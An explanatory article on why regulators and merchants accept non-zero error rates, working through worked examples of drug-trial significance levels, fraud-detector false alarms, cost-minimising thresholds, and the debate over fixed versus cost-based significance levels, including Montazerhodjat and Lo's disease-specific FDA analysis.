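# Acceptable Error Rates in Drug Approval and Fraud Control: Why Zero Is Rarely the Best Target

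## Two kinds of error and the trade between them

Many institutions have to accept or refuse cases before anyone can be certain which ones are good. A drug regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews clinical trial results and decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. An online merchant looks at an order from a stranger and decides whether to ship the goods. Either can accept a case it should have refused or refuse one it should have accepted. An acceptable error rate is the frequency of one of these mistakes that an institution tolerates because reducing it further would do more harm than good, either by causing more of the opposite mistake or by adding to the expense of checking. For drugs and payments, that rate is usually above zero.

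### Names for the errors

A *wrongful approval* is the approval of a drug that does not work or does more harm than good. A *missed cure* is a drug that works but is rejected or delayed by the regulator, or that no company finishes developing. In payments and public programmes, a *false alarm* is an honest payment, claim or person treated as fraudulent, and a *missed fraud* is a fraudulent payment or claim that goes through.

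The statistical terms for these errors have opposite meanings in the two fields. A drug trial is positive when the drug appears to work, so a false positive leads to a wrongful approval. A fraud detector is positive when a payment looks fraudulent, so a false positive is a false alarm. *A Survey of Credit Card Fraud Detection Techniques* (2016) accordingly defines the false positive rate as the portion of non-fraudulent transactions classified as fraudulent. Because "fewer false positives" means a stricter regulator but a more lenient merchant, the plain names for these errors are clearer.

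| | Accepting a bad case | Refusing a good case |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | wrongful approval (false positive, Type I error) | missed cure (false negative, Type II error) |
| Payments | missed fraud (false negative) | false alarm (false positive) |

The plain names for the two drug errors also cover somewhat more than the statistical terms. A Type I error concerns only whether the drug has the effect that the trial measured, and a drug can have that effect and still do more harm than good. A cure can also be missed without a Type II error, because it may never reach a trial.

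### Threshold, significance level, power and base rate

The *threshold* is the strength of evidence at which the regulator approves a drug or the merchant stops a payment. A fraud detector typically gives each payment a score, and the merchant stops payments that score above a cut-off. A drug trial compares patients who received the drug with patients who received a placebo or an older treatment. Statisticians then calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug had no effect. The drug passes if the p-value is below a level the company fixed in advance.

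That level is the *significance level* (α), the chance that a drug with no effect passes the test. In the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guidance document for drug companies, an α of 2.5% means a 1 in 40 chance of falsely concluding that a useless drug is beneficial. Many papers quote 5% for the same standard because they also count false findings of harm. The FDA warns that the true error rate could be higher than α if the test's assumptions don't hold.

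*Power* is the chance that a drug with a real effect of a given size passes its trial. Companies conventionally plan trials for 80% or 90% power, according to the FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trial designs. At 90% power, a trial fails one in ten drugs that have an effect of that size, so a failed trial does not prove that a drug is useless. The trial may have had too few patients. The equivalent figure for a fraud detector is the share of frauds it catches.

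Neither α nor power depends on how many of the candidates are any good. That is the *base rate*: the share of candidate drugs that work, or of payments that are fraudulent, before anyone examines the case at hand. It matters because the public mostly wants to know something that α does not measure, namely what share of the approved drugs do not work. This share is the *false discovery rate*. *P-values* (2016) gives the formula, which, with *b* for the share of candidates that work, is:

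false discovery rate = (1 − *b*) × α ÷ [*b* × power + (1 − *b*) × α]

The formula divides the number of useless drugs that pass by the number of all drugs that pass. The result can be far higher than α, though people often take an α of 5% to mean that only 5% of positive results are wrong. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) gives an example of 1,000 drug tests in which 10% of the drugs work, with α at 5% and power at 80%. The tests pass 80 working drugs and 45 useless ones, so 36% of the passes are wrong. With the same α and power, the figure would be about 6% if half the drugs worked, and 100% if all of them were homeopathic remedies identical to the placebo.

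Arjas and Gasbarra (2026), in *Is control of type I error rate needed*, argue that regulators should limit the probability that a claim of efficacy is false once somebody has made it, instead of the type I error rate (α). That probability depends on a prior judgement of how likely the drug was to work, and the regulator and the company would have to agree on one. A regulator can limit α without any such agreement, which is a practical advantage even though α is a less interesting quantity.

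### A thousand candidate drugs

Suppose that 1,000 candidate drugs enter pivotal trials, which are designed to supply the main evidence for approval, and that 100 of the drugs work. Each drug gets one trial, and the result decides whether it is approved. With α at 2.5%, the FDA's conventional level, and power at 90%, 90 of the 100 working drugs pass. So do 2.5% of the 900 that don't work, or about 22. About one in five approved drugs therefore doesn't work, and ten working drugs are rejected.

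The one-in-five figure depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody can observe directly. With the same trials, the figure would be about 3% if half the candidates worked and about 73% if only one in a hundred did.

A regulator who finds 22 useless drugs intolerable could keep the trials as they are and lower α to 0.1%. The effect on power follows from a formula in Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*. For a trial that compares two groups of *n* patients, everything about the trial's sensitivity goes into one number:

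θ = √(*n*/2) × δ/σ

Here δ is the drug's real effect and σ is the spread of outcomes from patient to patient. Power is Φ(θ − *z*), where *z* is the threshold that α sets, in standard errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under the bell curve up to a given point. At an α of 2.5%, *z* is 1.96, and 90% power requires a θ of about 3.24. Lowering α to 0.1% raises *z* to 3.09. If the trial stays the same, θ is still 3.24, so θ − *z* falls to 0.15 and power falls to about 56%.

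About one useless drug now passes instead of 22, and 56 working drugs pass instead of 90. The same formula gives the results for other levels of α:

| α | Useless drugs that pass (of 900) | Working drugs that pass (of 100) | Working drugs missed | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 48% |
| 2.5% | 22.5 | 90 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.25% | 2.3 | 67 | 33 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 56 | 44 | 2% |
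| 0.001% | 0.01 | 15 | 85 | under 0.1% |

Each further cut in α loses more working drugs for every useless drug it keeps out. Going from 10% to 2.5% keeps out nine useless drugs for every working drug lost. Going from 2.5% to 0.1% keeps out about 22 useless drugs but loses 34 working ones. The last step in the table keeps out the one remaining useless drug and loses another 41 working ones. At an α of exactly zero, no drug passes, because the evidence required would be infinitely strong.

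Scientists in many fields have had a similar dispute over a proposal to cut the usual threshold for new findings from 0.05 to 0.005. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) objects that Type II errors would inevitably rise and that the proposal did not estimate by how much. In this set of drugs, an estimated 23 more working drugs would fail. This figure comes from the 0.25% row, because splitting 0.005 between benefit and harm leaves 0.25% for each.

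In the table, all working drugs are equally effective, but real drugs differ. A drug with twice the effect has twice the θ and would pass at an α of 0.1% almost every time. The working drugs that a strict threshold rejects mostly have modest effects, though a modest effect on a common disease can still do a great deal of good. The best row depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the table doesn't show.

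### A million payments

Fraud is much rarer among payments than success is among candidate drugs, so a detector that rarely flags honest payments can still be wrong about most of the payments it flags. If 1,000 of one million payments are fraudulent, a detector that catches 90% of the frauds and flags 1% of the honest payments will stop 900 frauds and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest payments. About 92% of its 10,890 flags will be wrong.

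A fraud detector that clears 99 out of 100 honest customers has a false positive rate of 1%. *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (2019) warns that a low false positive rate makes a detector look better than it is when honest payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones. Medical screening has the same problem. In an example from Colquhoun, a test for mild cognitive impairment detects 80% of people who have the condition and correctly clears 95% of those who do not. At a prevalence of 1%, 86% of its positive results are wrong.

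The base rate in the example is, if anything, too high. The European Banking Authority's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), prepared with the European Central Bank, puts card fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024 at 0.033% of the value of payments and about 0.015% of their number, or roughly 150 frauds per million payments. At that rate, the same detector would stop 135 frauds per million payments, and almost 99% of its flags would be wrong.

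The detector can still be useful. It stops nine frauds in ten and flags about 11 honest payments for each fraud it stops, a ratio a merchant might or might not accept. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes that trying to catch a larger share of fraud is likely to raise the rate of false alarms too. The size of the increase depends on the detector. If the scores of honest and fraudulent payments follow two bell curves of equal width, like the results of the drug trials, then a merchant who wants to catch 990 of the 1,000 frauds must flag 10% of honest payments, or 99,900. To catch 999, the merchant must flag about 302,000, which adds more than 22,000 false alarms for each of the nine extra frauds caught.

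If a thousand of a merchant's million payments are fraudulent, the merchant can be sure of stopping them all only by refusing every payment. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about the payments industry, says a business could eliminate fraud by "never trusting anyone in any circumstance". In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, he gives the example of a shop that insists on a firm handshake before each sale. The rule would work well against international fraud gangs, who are too far away to shake hands, but it would also shut out most honest customers for the same reason.

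### Moving the threshold and buying a better test

If the number of patients in a drug trial or the data available to a fraud detector is fixed, the only choice is where to set the threshold. One error rate can then fall only if the other rises. Institutions can also pay for a better test, such as a larger trial or a detector with more data, which can reduce both error rates at once.

In drug trials, the usual way to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other is to enrol more patients. In Grieve's sample-size formula, the number of patients rises with the square of θ, which increases as α falls or power rises. Cutting α from 2.5% to 0.1% while keeping 90% power raises θ from 3.24 to 4.37, which requires about 1.8 times as many patients. Grieve's running example is a trial in restless legs syndrome, where a worthwhile drug improves a symptom score by 4 points and the standard deviation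 between patients is 8. For 90% power, such a trial needs about 84 patients per group at an α of 2.5% and about 153 at 0.1%.

Using the larger trial for all 1,000 candidates would recover the 34 working drugs that the stricter threshold had rejected, while still passing only about one useless drug. It would also require about 138,000 more volunteers, or about 4,000 for each drug recovered. Larger trials also tend to take longer, so patients outside them wait longer for the result. No finite trial brings either error rate to zero.

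Fraud detectors improve through better models and more information. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) reports raising the share of flags that were correct from about 12% to 41%, which cuts the false alarms per fraud caught from more than seven to about one and a half. A merchant can also raise the share of correct flags by flagging fewer payments, so a fair comparison holds the share of fraud caught constant.

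Gathering more information has drawbacks too, and honest customers often bear some of them. A merchant who requires an account learns a customer's history and can focus checks on newcomers, but some buyers will leave rather than register. McKenzie describes guest checkout as a decision to accept more fraud in return for more sales. Even a check that customers don't see adds some delay to every payment.

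People who argue about error rates often confuse the choice of a test with the choice of its threshold. A bank may well be able to cut fraud without troubling honest customers if it pays for a better detector, but not if it only makes its current one more sensitive. It is also a mistake to conclude that nothing needs improving because the current threshold is the best one for the current test, since the test itself may be poor value.

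A regulator with a better test must still choose a threshold. With 153 patients per group, it could use the whole improvement to reduce wrongful approvals by setting α at 0.1%, and the trials would pass 90 working drugs and one useless one. If it left α at 2.5%, the same trials would pass 99 working drugs and 22 useless ones.

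## The threshold that minimises expected cost

To find a threshold's *expected cost*, a merchant or a regulator can multiply the cost of each possible error by its probability and add up the results. The best threshold is the one with the lowest expected cost.

### The cut-off for a single case

Suppose that a payment has a probability *p* of being fraudulent. If the merchant lets it through, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a missed fraud. If the merchant stops it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, because stopping a payment is a mistake only if the customer is honest. The merchant should therefore stop the payment when

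*p* × cost of missed fraud > (1 − *p*) × cost of false alarm

Solving for *p* gives the cut-off probability:

cut-off = cost of false alarm ÷ (cost of false alarm + cost of missed fraud)

If a missed fraud costs $90 and a false alarm costs $10, the cut-off is 10%. A payment with a 5% chance of being fraudulent then has an expected cost of $4.50 if the merchant accepts it and $9.50 if the merchant stops it. The merchant should accept it, even though one in twenty payments like it will be fraudulent. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of $900 and $100 would give the same cut-off.

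The rule for drugs is the mirror image, because the regulator needs a minimum probability for accepting a case instead of one for refusing it. If *q* is the probability that a drug works, given the trial results, the regulator should approve it when

*q* > cost of wrongful approval ÷ (cost of wrongful approval + cost of missed cure)

If a wrongful approval does three times as much harm as a missed cure, a drug needs a 75% chance of working to justify approval. If a missed cure does three times as much harm, 25% is enough, so the regulator should approve some drugs that probably don't work.

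Medical researchers have applied the same reasoning to individual patients since the 1970s. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) describes it for choices such as whether a woman at risk of breast cancer should have regular mammograms or take preventive drugs. For a treatment that makes a disease less severe, the cut-off is the harm of treating a healthy patient, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of leaving an ill patient untreated. The doctor only needs to know whether the probability of illness is above or below the cut-off, not its exact value.

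### The best error rates for a test

A regulator that sets one significance level for many drugs needs the rule in terms of error rates. Grieve's review gives the expected cost per candidate drug, which, with *b* for the base rate as before, is:

expected cost = α × (1 − *b*) × Cα + β × *b* × Cβ

Here β is the chance that the trial misses a working drug (one minus the power), Cα is the cost of a wrongful approval and Cβ is the cost of missing a working drug. The same formula works for payments if α is the share of honest payments that the merchant stops and β is the share of frauds that get through.

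For trials whose results follow a bell curve, Grieve also gives the α that minimises this cost:

α = Φ(−ln(ω)/θ − θ/2), where ω = (1 − *b*) × Cα ÷ (*b* × Cβ)

As before, θ measures the sensitivity of the trial. The new quantity, ω, is the cost ratio multiplied by the odds that a candidate doesn't work. For the 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work, and the original trials with a θ of 3.24, the formula gives these results:

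| Relative harm | Best α | Useless drugs that pass (of 900) | Working drugs missed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approval 10 times as bad | 0.13% | 1.2 | 41 |
| Both errors equally bad | 1.1% | 9.7 | 17 |
| Missed cure 3 times as bad | 2.5% | 22.5 | 10 |
| Missed cure 10 times as bad | 5.6% | 51 | 5 |

The FDA's conventional α of 2.5% is best for these drugs only if a missed cure is about three times as bad as a wrongful approval. If half of the candidates worked, a wrongful approval would have to be three times as bad as a missed cure instead. A regulator that uses the same α in fields with very different base rates therefore acts as if the relative harm of the two errors differed between those fields, probably without intending to.

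The conventional α of 2.5% can still come close to the optimum. Grieve's restless legs example has 64 patients per group and weights a Type I error three times as heavily as a Type II error. The best α is then 3.6%, at which the trial would miss a worthwhile drug 15% of the time. At 2.5%, it would miss one 19% of the time, but the expected cost would be only about 3% higher.

### The curve of achievable errors

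Statisticians compare thresholds using a *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, which plots each threshold as a point with α on the horizontal axis and power on the vertical axis. The strictest threshold is at the bottom left, where nothing passes, and the most lenient is at the top right, where everything does. A test no better than a coin toss gives a straight diagonal line between them. A better test gives a curve that bows towards the top left corner, where every working drug passes and no useless one does.

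The slope of the curve is the extra power that the regulator gains for each extra unit of α. Suppose the regulator relaxes the threshold slightly, so that α rises by a small amount *d*. The expected cost of wrongful approvals rises by (1 − *b*) × Cα × *d*, and the expected cost of missed cures falls by *b* × Cβ × slope × *d*. Relaxing the threshold is worthwhile until the two amounts are equal, which happens where

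slope = (1 − *b*) × Cα ÷ (*b* × Cβ)

The right-hand side is ω again. For the 1,000 drugs, the slope is about 0.3 at an α of 10%, 3 at 2.5% and 117 at 0.1%. If both errors are equally bad, ω is 9, because there are nine useless candidates for each working one. The curve has that slope at an α of 1.1%. On the graph, all points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope ω, and the best threshold is where the curve touches the lowest-cost line that meets it.

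The slope condition and the cut-off probability are the same rule. The slope at any threshold equals the *likelihood ratio* there, which is how many times more likely that exact result is if the drug works than if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds before the trial by this ratio gives the odds after it. With equal costs, a drug that only just passes starts with odds of 1 to 9 and ends with odds of 1 to 1, which is the 50% chance of working that the cut-off formula requires. Most drugs that pass do so by a wider margin, so only about one in ten approved drugs would be useless, even though the cut-off is 50%.

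Because fraud is rare, the merchant needs much stronger evidence to act. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the required slope is 999 ÷ 9, or 111. The merchant should stop a payment only if its score is at least 111 times as common among frauds as among honest payments.

### When the best error rate is zero

A test that separates good cases from bad ones perfectly has a curve that passes through the top left corner, so nobody has to accept either error. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, mention a test that can give certainty. If someone asks whether a bag contains a black ball, drawing one proves that it does. This test gives certainty in only one direction, because failing to draw a black ball proves nothing unless the bag is empty. *The Rise of Null Hypothesis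 Significance Testing (NHST)* (2026), a history of the subject, notes that errors are unavoidable as long as the two distributions of results overlap. The distributions overlap in drug trials because patients vary.

The best rate for an error is also zero if that error is infinitely costly compared with the other. If that error is missed fraud, the cut-off falls to 0%, and the merchant must refuse every payment that has any chance of being fraudulent. Some people argue on moral or legal grounds that one error is incomparably worse than the other. In drug approval, though, both errors can kill people, and the formula gives no answer if a regulator treats both costs as infinite.

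In the remaining case, even the strongest available evidence is too weak to act on. Suppose the merchant's detector sorts payments into bands, and the most suspicious band is only 50 times as common among frauds as among honest payments. A payment in that band has about a 5% chance of being fraudulent, which is below the 10% cut-off. The merchant should then ignore the detector and stop no payments, which avoids all false alarms but lets every fraud through.

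The ROC curve of an ordinary trial shows why these conditions are rare. When results follow two bell curves of equal width, the slope at a threshold of *z* standard errors is e^(θ*z* − θ²/2), which grows without limit as *z* rises. The curve therefore has slope ω at some α above zero, however large ω is, as long as it is finite. A regulator who considered a wrongful approval 1,000 times as bad as a missed cure should still accept an α of about 1 in 200,000, at which 12 of the 100 working drugs would pass.

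Real trials depart from this curve for the most extreme results, because these may come from faulty or fraudulent trials. If one useless drug in 100 had a trial that looked perfect, no result could be more than 100 times as likely for a working drug as for a useless one. At a base rate of 10%, a regulator who considered a wrongful approval more than 11 times as bad as a missed cure should approve nothing based on one trial. Auditing trials or asking for a second one would help such a regulator more than lowering α.

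### Who decides how bad each error is

Neyman and Pearson, who founded the modern theory of testing, did not say how to weigh the errors. They gave up on finding out whether any particular hypothesis was true and looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run. They proved that, for any given α, the most powerful test of one specific hypothesis against another rejects the first when the likelihood ratio passes a fixed value. These tests produce the highest ROC curve that the data allow.

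They left the choice of a point on that curve to others. They cited a problem Laplace had considered, of how many judges should have to vote for a conviction. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. Mathematics could show how to control both risks, but the balance "must be left to the investigator". Their proof nevertheless contains something like a cost ratio. They minimised α minus a constant times the power, and chose the constant that gave the α they wanted. To choose a threshold by its costs, one instead sets the constant first and lets it determine α.

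Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, made the costs part of the theory. According to MacTutor's online biography *Abraham Wald*, he defined loss functions in a 1939 paper that treated hypothesis testing as a special case of a general decision problem. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald judged a procedure by its *risk*, the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the expected cost of gathering the data. The loss could depend on the size of a mistake as well as its kind. In one example, a buyer inspects a sample from a batch of goods, and the loss from accepting a bad batch grows with the share of defective items.

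Wald took the loss function as given. He admitted that losses could be hard to quantify, especially when the decision was whether to accept a scientific hypothesis. For such cases he suggested assigning a loss of 1 to every wrong decision and 0 to every correct one. This makes the calculation possible, but it treats all errors as equally harmful.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make value judgements when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner argued that people should demand far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He considered the choice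 of a significance level a value judgement of this kind.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Suppose that tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but too low to justify vaccinating children, so no single decision about whether to accept the hypothesis would suit both uses.

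Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he called the objection one of the weightiest difficulties for his own view. Steele later argued in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policy makers must, for practical reasons, make value judgements.

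A regulator can't leave the question open, as Jeffrey's scientist can, because somebody has to decide whether a company may sell the drug. Delaying the decision keeps the drug from patients in the meantime, just as a refusal would. The regulator could publish a probability and let doctors choose, but that would amount to approving every drug, and each doctor would then need a threshold. Jeffrey did allow that a scientist might take on the job of making a separate decision for each use, which is what a regulator does when approving drugs for particular uses. By his reasoning, the regulator's threshold should differ from one use to another.

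### The dispute over fixed significance levels

Most trials use the same few error rates whatever the disease. Manski considers this indefensible. He finds nothing in the theory of testing that justifies the usual α and power, or that explains why doctors should tolerate a Type II error rate two to four times the Type I rate. The convention also does not account for how much patients lose when an error occurs.

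Manski gives the example of an early trial of the drugs lopinavir and ritonavir for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received standard care alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers reported that they had observed no benefit. Manski argues that doctors could reasonably have read the result as suggestive of a benefit, and that it made little sense to favour standard care when no good standard treatment existed. The much larger RECOVERY trial later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. Manski's argument concerns what doctors should have done with the evidence they had, so the later finding doesn't refute it, but it does show how a demanding threshold can keep doctors from adopting an ineffective treatment.

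When people cannot agree on a base rate, Manski recommends using *minimax regret*. Regret is the probability of choosing the worse treatment multiplied by the loss from choosing it. The decision-maker calculates each rule's regret in every possible situation, then picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski adds that Rudner and others were wrong to assume that one must accept or reject a hypothesis before acting. A doctor can choose a treatment without accepting any of the hypotheses that fit the evidence.

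Manski and his colleague Tetenov applied the criterion to a trial in which 1,939 melanoma patients had either surgery to remove lymph nodes or observation. The trial's designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-point difference in survival, which implies a regret of 0.17 × 0.05, or 0.0085. Manski and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret within that limit. They had to assume that lymphoedema, a swelling that the surgery can cause, reduces a patient's welfare by a fifth.

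This criterion would change drug approval drastically. In common settings, it is close to choosing whichever treatment had the better average result in the trial, and a drug with no effect will beat a placebo about half the time. Approving such a drug is harmless only if it has no side effects and costs nothing, so the trial's outcome measure would have to include side effects and cost.

*Statistical Significance Revisited*, a 2026 defence of significance testing, derives a cost-based threshold for a factory that sorts good devices from faulty ones. In both of the cases it plots, the best α is above 7%, which is more lenient than the usual levels. But the paper argues that the costs are often impossible to determine. A false conclusion that the planet is warming, for example, would have no single cost, because so many different decisions depend on it. The paper says that drug trials can reasonably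 minimise false positives instead of putting a cost on them. It also argues that nobody can compute the base rate in practice.

The climate example makes the same point as Jeffrey's example of vaccines and monkeys, and it is a good reason not to attach one cost to a general scientific claim. It applies less to a regulator deciding on a particular drug for particular patients. "Minimise false positives" can't guide a regulator by itself either, because it leads to an α of zero. Anyone who chooses an α of 2.5% instead has accepted some false positives to reduce false negatives, whether or not they wrote down the costs.

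The critics have not solved the measurement problem either. Manski assumes that patient welfare is known and leaves measuring it to health economists, whose work he says is also too attached to convention. One way to measure the costs is to ask patients. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* describes a method for setting the significance threshold from patients' stated preferences. The rationale is that people with a fast-moving disease may accept more uncertainty in return for earlier access.

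A fixed level is practical because a company knows it before the trial and nobody can adjust it to suit the result. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) points out that the standard theory requires researchers to choose α without looking at the data. A cost-based level can meet this requirement if the regulator settles the costs in advance. If companies and patient groups could get the costs revised once the results were in, the stated error rates would no longer mean much.

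The measurement problem matters more when the cost ratio is more uncertain. Suppose the two errors are in fact equally bad for the 1,000 candidate drugs. A regulator who misjudged the ratio by a factor of two, in either direction, would choose an α with an expected cost only 6% to 8% above the minimum. Misjudging the ratio by a factor of ten would raise the expected cost by more than half if the regulator was too strict, and roughly double it if the regulator was too lenient.

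## Calculating an approval threshold for a drug

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) used public health statistics to estimate the harm from each kind of error for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. It tried to address the objection that nobody can measure the harms needed to set such a threshold. Montazerhodjat and Lo then calculated the α that would minimise the expected harm for each disease. They call the method *Bayesian decision analysis* because it combines the harm from errors with a prior probability that the drug works. For pancreatic cancer, the best α was 27.9%, about eleven times the usual 2.5%.

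### Harm during and after the trial

The model concerns a trial with two groups of *n* patients. One group takes the drug and the other takes a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either works, or has harmful side effects and no benefit. The regulator approves it if it passes the trial. The costs are harms to patients' health, not money:

| | After the trial, if the drug fails | After the trial, if the drug passes | During the trial |
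|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doesn't work | 0 | *N* × c₁ | *n* × c₁ |
| Drug works | *N* × c₂ | 0 | *n* × γ × *N* × c₂ |

Here *N* is the number of people in the United States with the disease, c₁ is the harm to each patient who takes a useless drug, and c₂ is the harm to each patient who misses out on a working one.

The harms in the last column occur whatever the trial's result. If the drug is useless, the *n* patients who take it in the trial suffer its side effects. If it works, a larger trial makes everyone with the disease wait longer. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that each extra patient per group adds a fixed fraction, γ, of the harm of never having the drug, which they set at 0.00004. The delay from a trial with 1,000 patients per group then does 4% as much harm as rejecting the drug would. If a rejection would leave patients without the drug for 20 years, 4% of that harm corresponds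 to a delay of about ten months.

With *b* for the prior probability and β as before, the expected cost is

expected cost = (1 − *b*) × c₁ × (α × *N* + *n*) + *b* × c₂ × *N* × (β + γ × *n*)

### Measuring the harm per patient

For c₂, Montazerhodjat and Lo use the severity of the disease, which they calculate from a 2010 study of ill health in the United States:

severity = (*D* + YLD) ÷ (*D* + *N*)

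*D* is the number of people who died of the disease that year. YLD stands for *years lived with disability*. To calculate it, health researchers multiply the number of people in each state of ill health by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death). Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005, and the last phase of cancer without medication has a weight of 0.519.

Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and lose 20,000 years to disability, and another 10,000 people die of it. The severity is 30,000 ÷ 110,000, or 0.27. Montazerhodjat and Lo use age-adjusted rates instead of raw numbers, but the calculation is otherwise the same. It gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, 0.49 for cirrhosis of the liver and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The figures reflect the treatments patients already receive, so a disease with good treatments has a low severity.

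They calculate c₁ by putting the study's figures for the adverse effects of medical treatment into the same formula. They use the result, 0.07, for every drug and every disease.

### Finding the threshold and the size of the trial

The regulator in the model chooses both the number of patients and the *critical value*, another name for the threshold *z* in standard errors. The best critical value depends on the trial's sensitivity, θ. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that a working drug improves the average outcome by σ/8, one eighth of the spread between patients, so

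θ = (1/8) × √(*n*/2)

This effect is small. The worthwhile drug in Grieve's restless legs example improves the outcome by σ/2, four times as much, so a trial needs 16 times as many patients to detect the smaller effect equally well.

With a prior of 50%, the formula for the best α from the previous section becomes

critical value = θ/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/θ

If the two errors were equally harmful, the logarithm would be zero and the critical value would lie halfway between the average results for useless and working drugs. For pancreatic cancer, *n* is 1,027, so θ is 2.83. The severity ratio is 0.71 ÷ 0.07, or about 10.1, and its logarithm is 2.32. The critical value is therefore 1.42 − 0.82, or about 0.60. The published value is 0.587, and the difference comes from rounding the severities. A useless drug has a 27.9% chance of beating the placebo by at least 0.587 standard errors.

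The best *n* is the one at which the harm from adding another patient to each group equals the harm that the greater accuracy prevents. About 22,700 Americans had pancreatic cancer. Each extra patient per group adds 0.07 units of harm if the drug is useless and 0.64 if it works, where one unit is the complete loss of one patient's health.

The expected cost formula shows how the resulting trial compares with a conventional one that has an α of 2.5% and 90% power:

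| Harm, pancreatic cancer | 1,027 per group, α = 27.9% | 1,345 per group, α = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drug: wrongful approval | 442 | 40 |
| Useless drug: side effects during the trial | 72 | 94 |
| Working drug: missed cure | 200 | 1,610 |
| Working drug: delay | 661 | 866 |
| Expected harm with a 50% prior | 687 | 1,305 |

By this calculation, the conventional trial does almost twice as much harm as the other, mainly because it misses one in ten drugs that work, compared with about one in 80.

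Delay is the largest item in the first column, so the result depends heavily on γ, for which Montazerhodjat and Lo give no derivation. If γ were half as large, the best trial would have about 1,560 patients per group and the best α would be about 14%. The argument for a lenient threshold in pancreatic cancer is therefore partly an argument for a short trial, which is worse at distinguishing effective drugs from useless ones.

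### Thresholds for different diseases

The first four columns below come from the 2015 version of the analysis. The last column applies the same formula to the same trials, but with a prior of 10%.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best α, 50% prior | Best α, 10% prior (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 8.5% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 5% |
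| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% | 4% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 2% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer in its abstract. The 2015 figure for pancreatic cancer is just above the later range, and the one for prostate cancer is at the bottom of its range, so the revision changed neither conclusion. According to Grieve, the 2019 model also bounds the trial's power, which the 2015 model does not do.

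The severity of the disease explains most of the variation in α. The number of patients matters mainly for diseases with fewer than about 200,000 patients, because the harms from errors and from delay both grow in proportion to it. Pneumonia from respiratory syncytial virus, which affected only about 15,000 people, has a severity of 0.07 and a best α of 4.5%. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease is almost as severe, at 0.06, but affected 32 million people and has a best α of 1.5%. The larger number of patients justifies a larger trial, which allows a stricter threshold.

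*A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, cited the analysis to argue that the FDA is "far too conservative". The 2015 results support this for 20 of the 25 diseases, but the usual α is too lenient for the other five. For 22 of the 25, the best trial is larger than a conventional trial with 90% power to detect the same effect. On these assumptions, the typical drug should face a more lenient threshold but a longer trial.

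Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated the disease severity at which a conventional trial, with an α of 2.5% and 90% power, would be best. The result is 0.02, and they conclude that current standards suit only innocuous diseases. That conclusion requires the 50% prior. With a 10% prior, the same trial would be best at a severity of about 0.21, which is their figure for leukaemia.

### The prior probability

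Montazerhodjat and Lo defend the 50% prior by appealing to *equipoise*, the principle that experts should be genuinely uncertain which treatment is better when a trial begins. But experts can be uncertain about a drug without believing it has an even chance of working.

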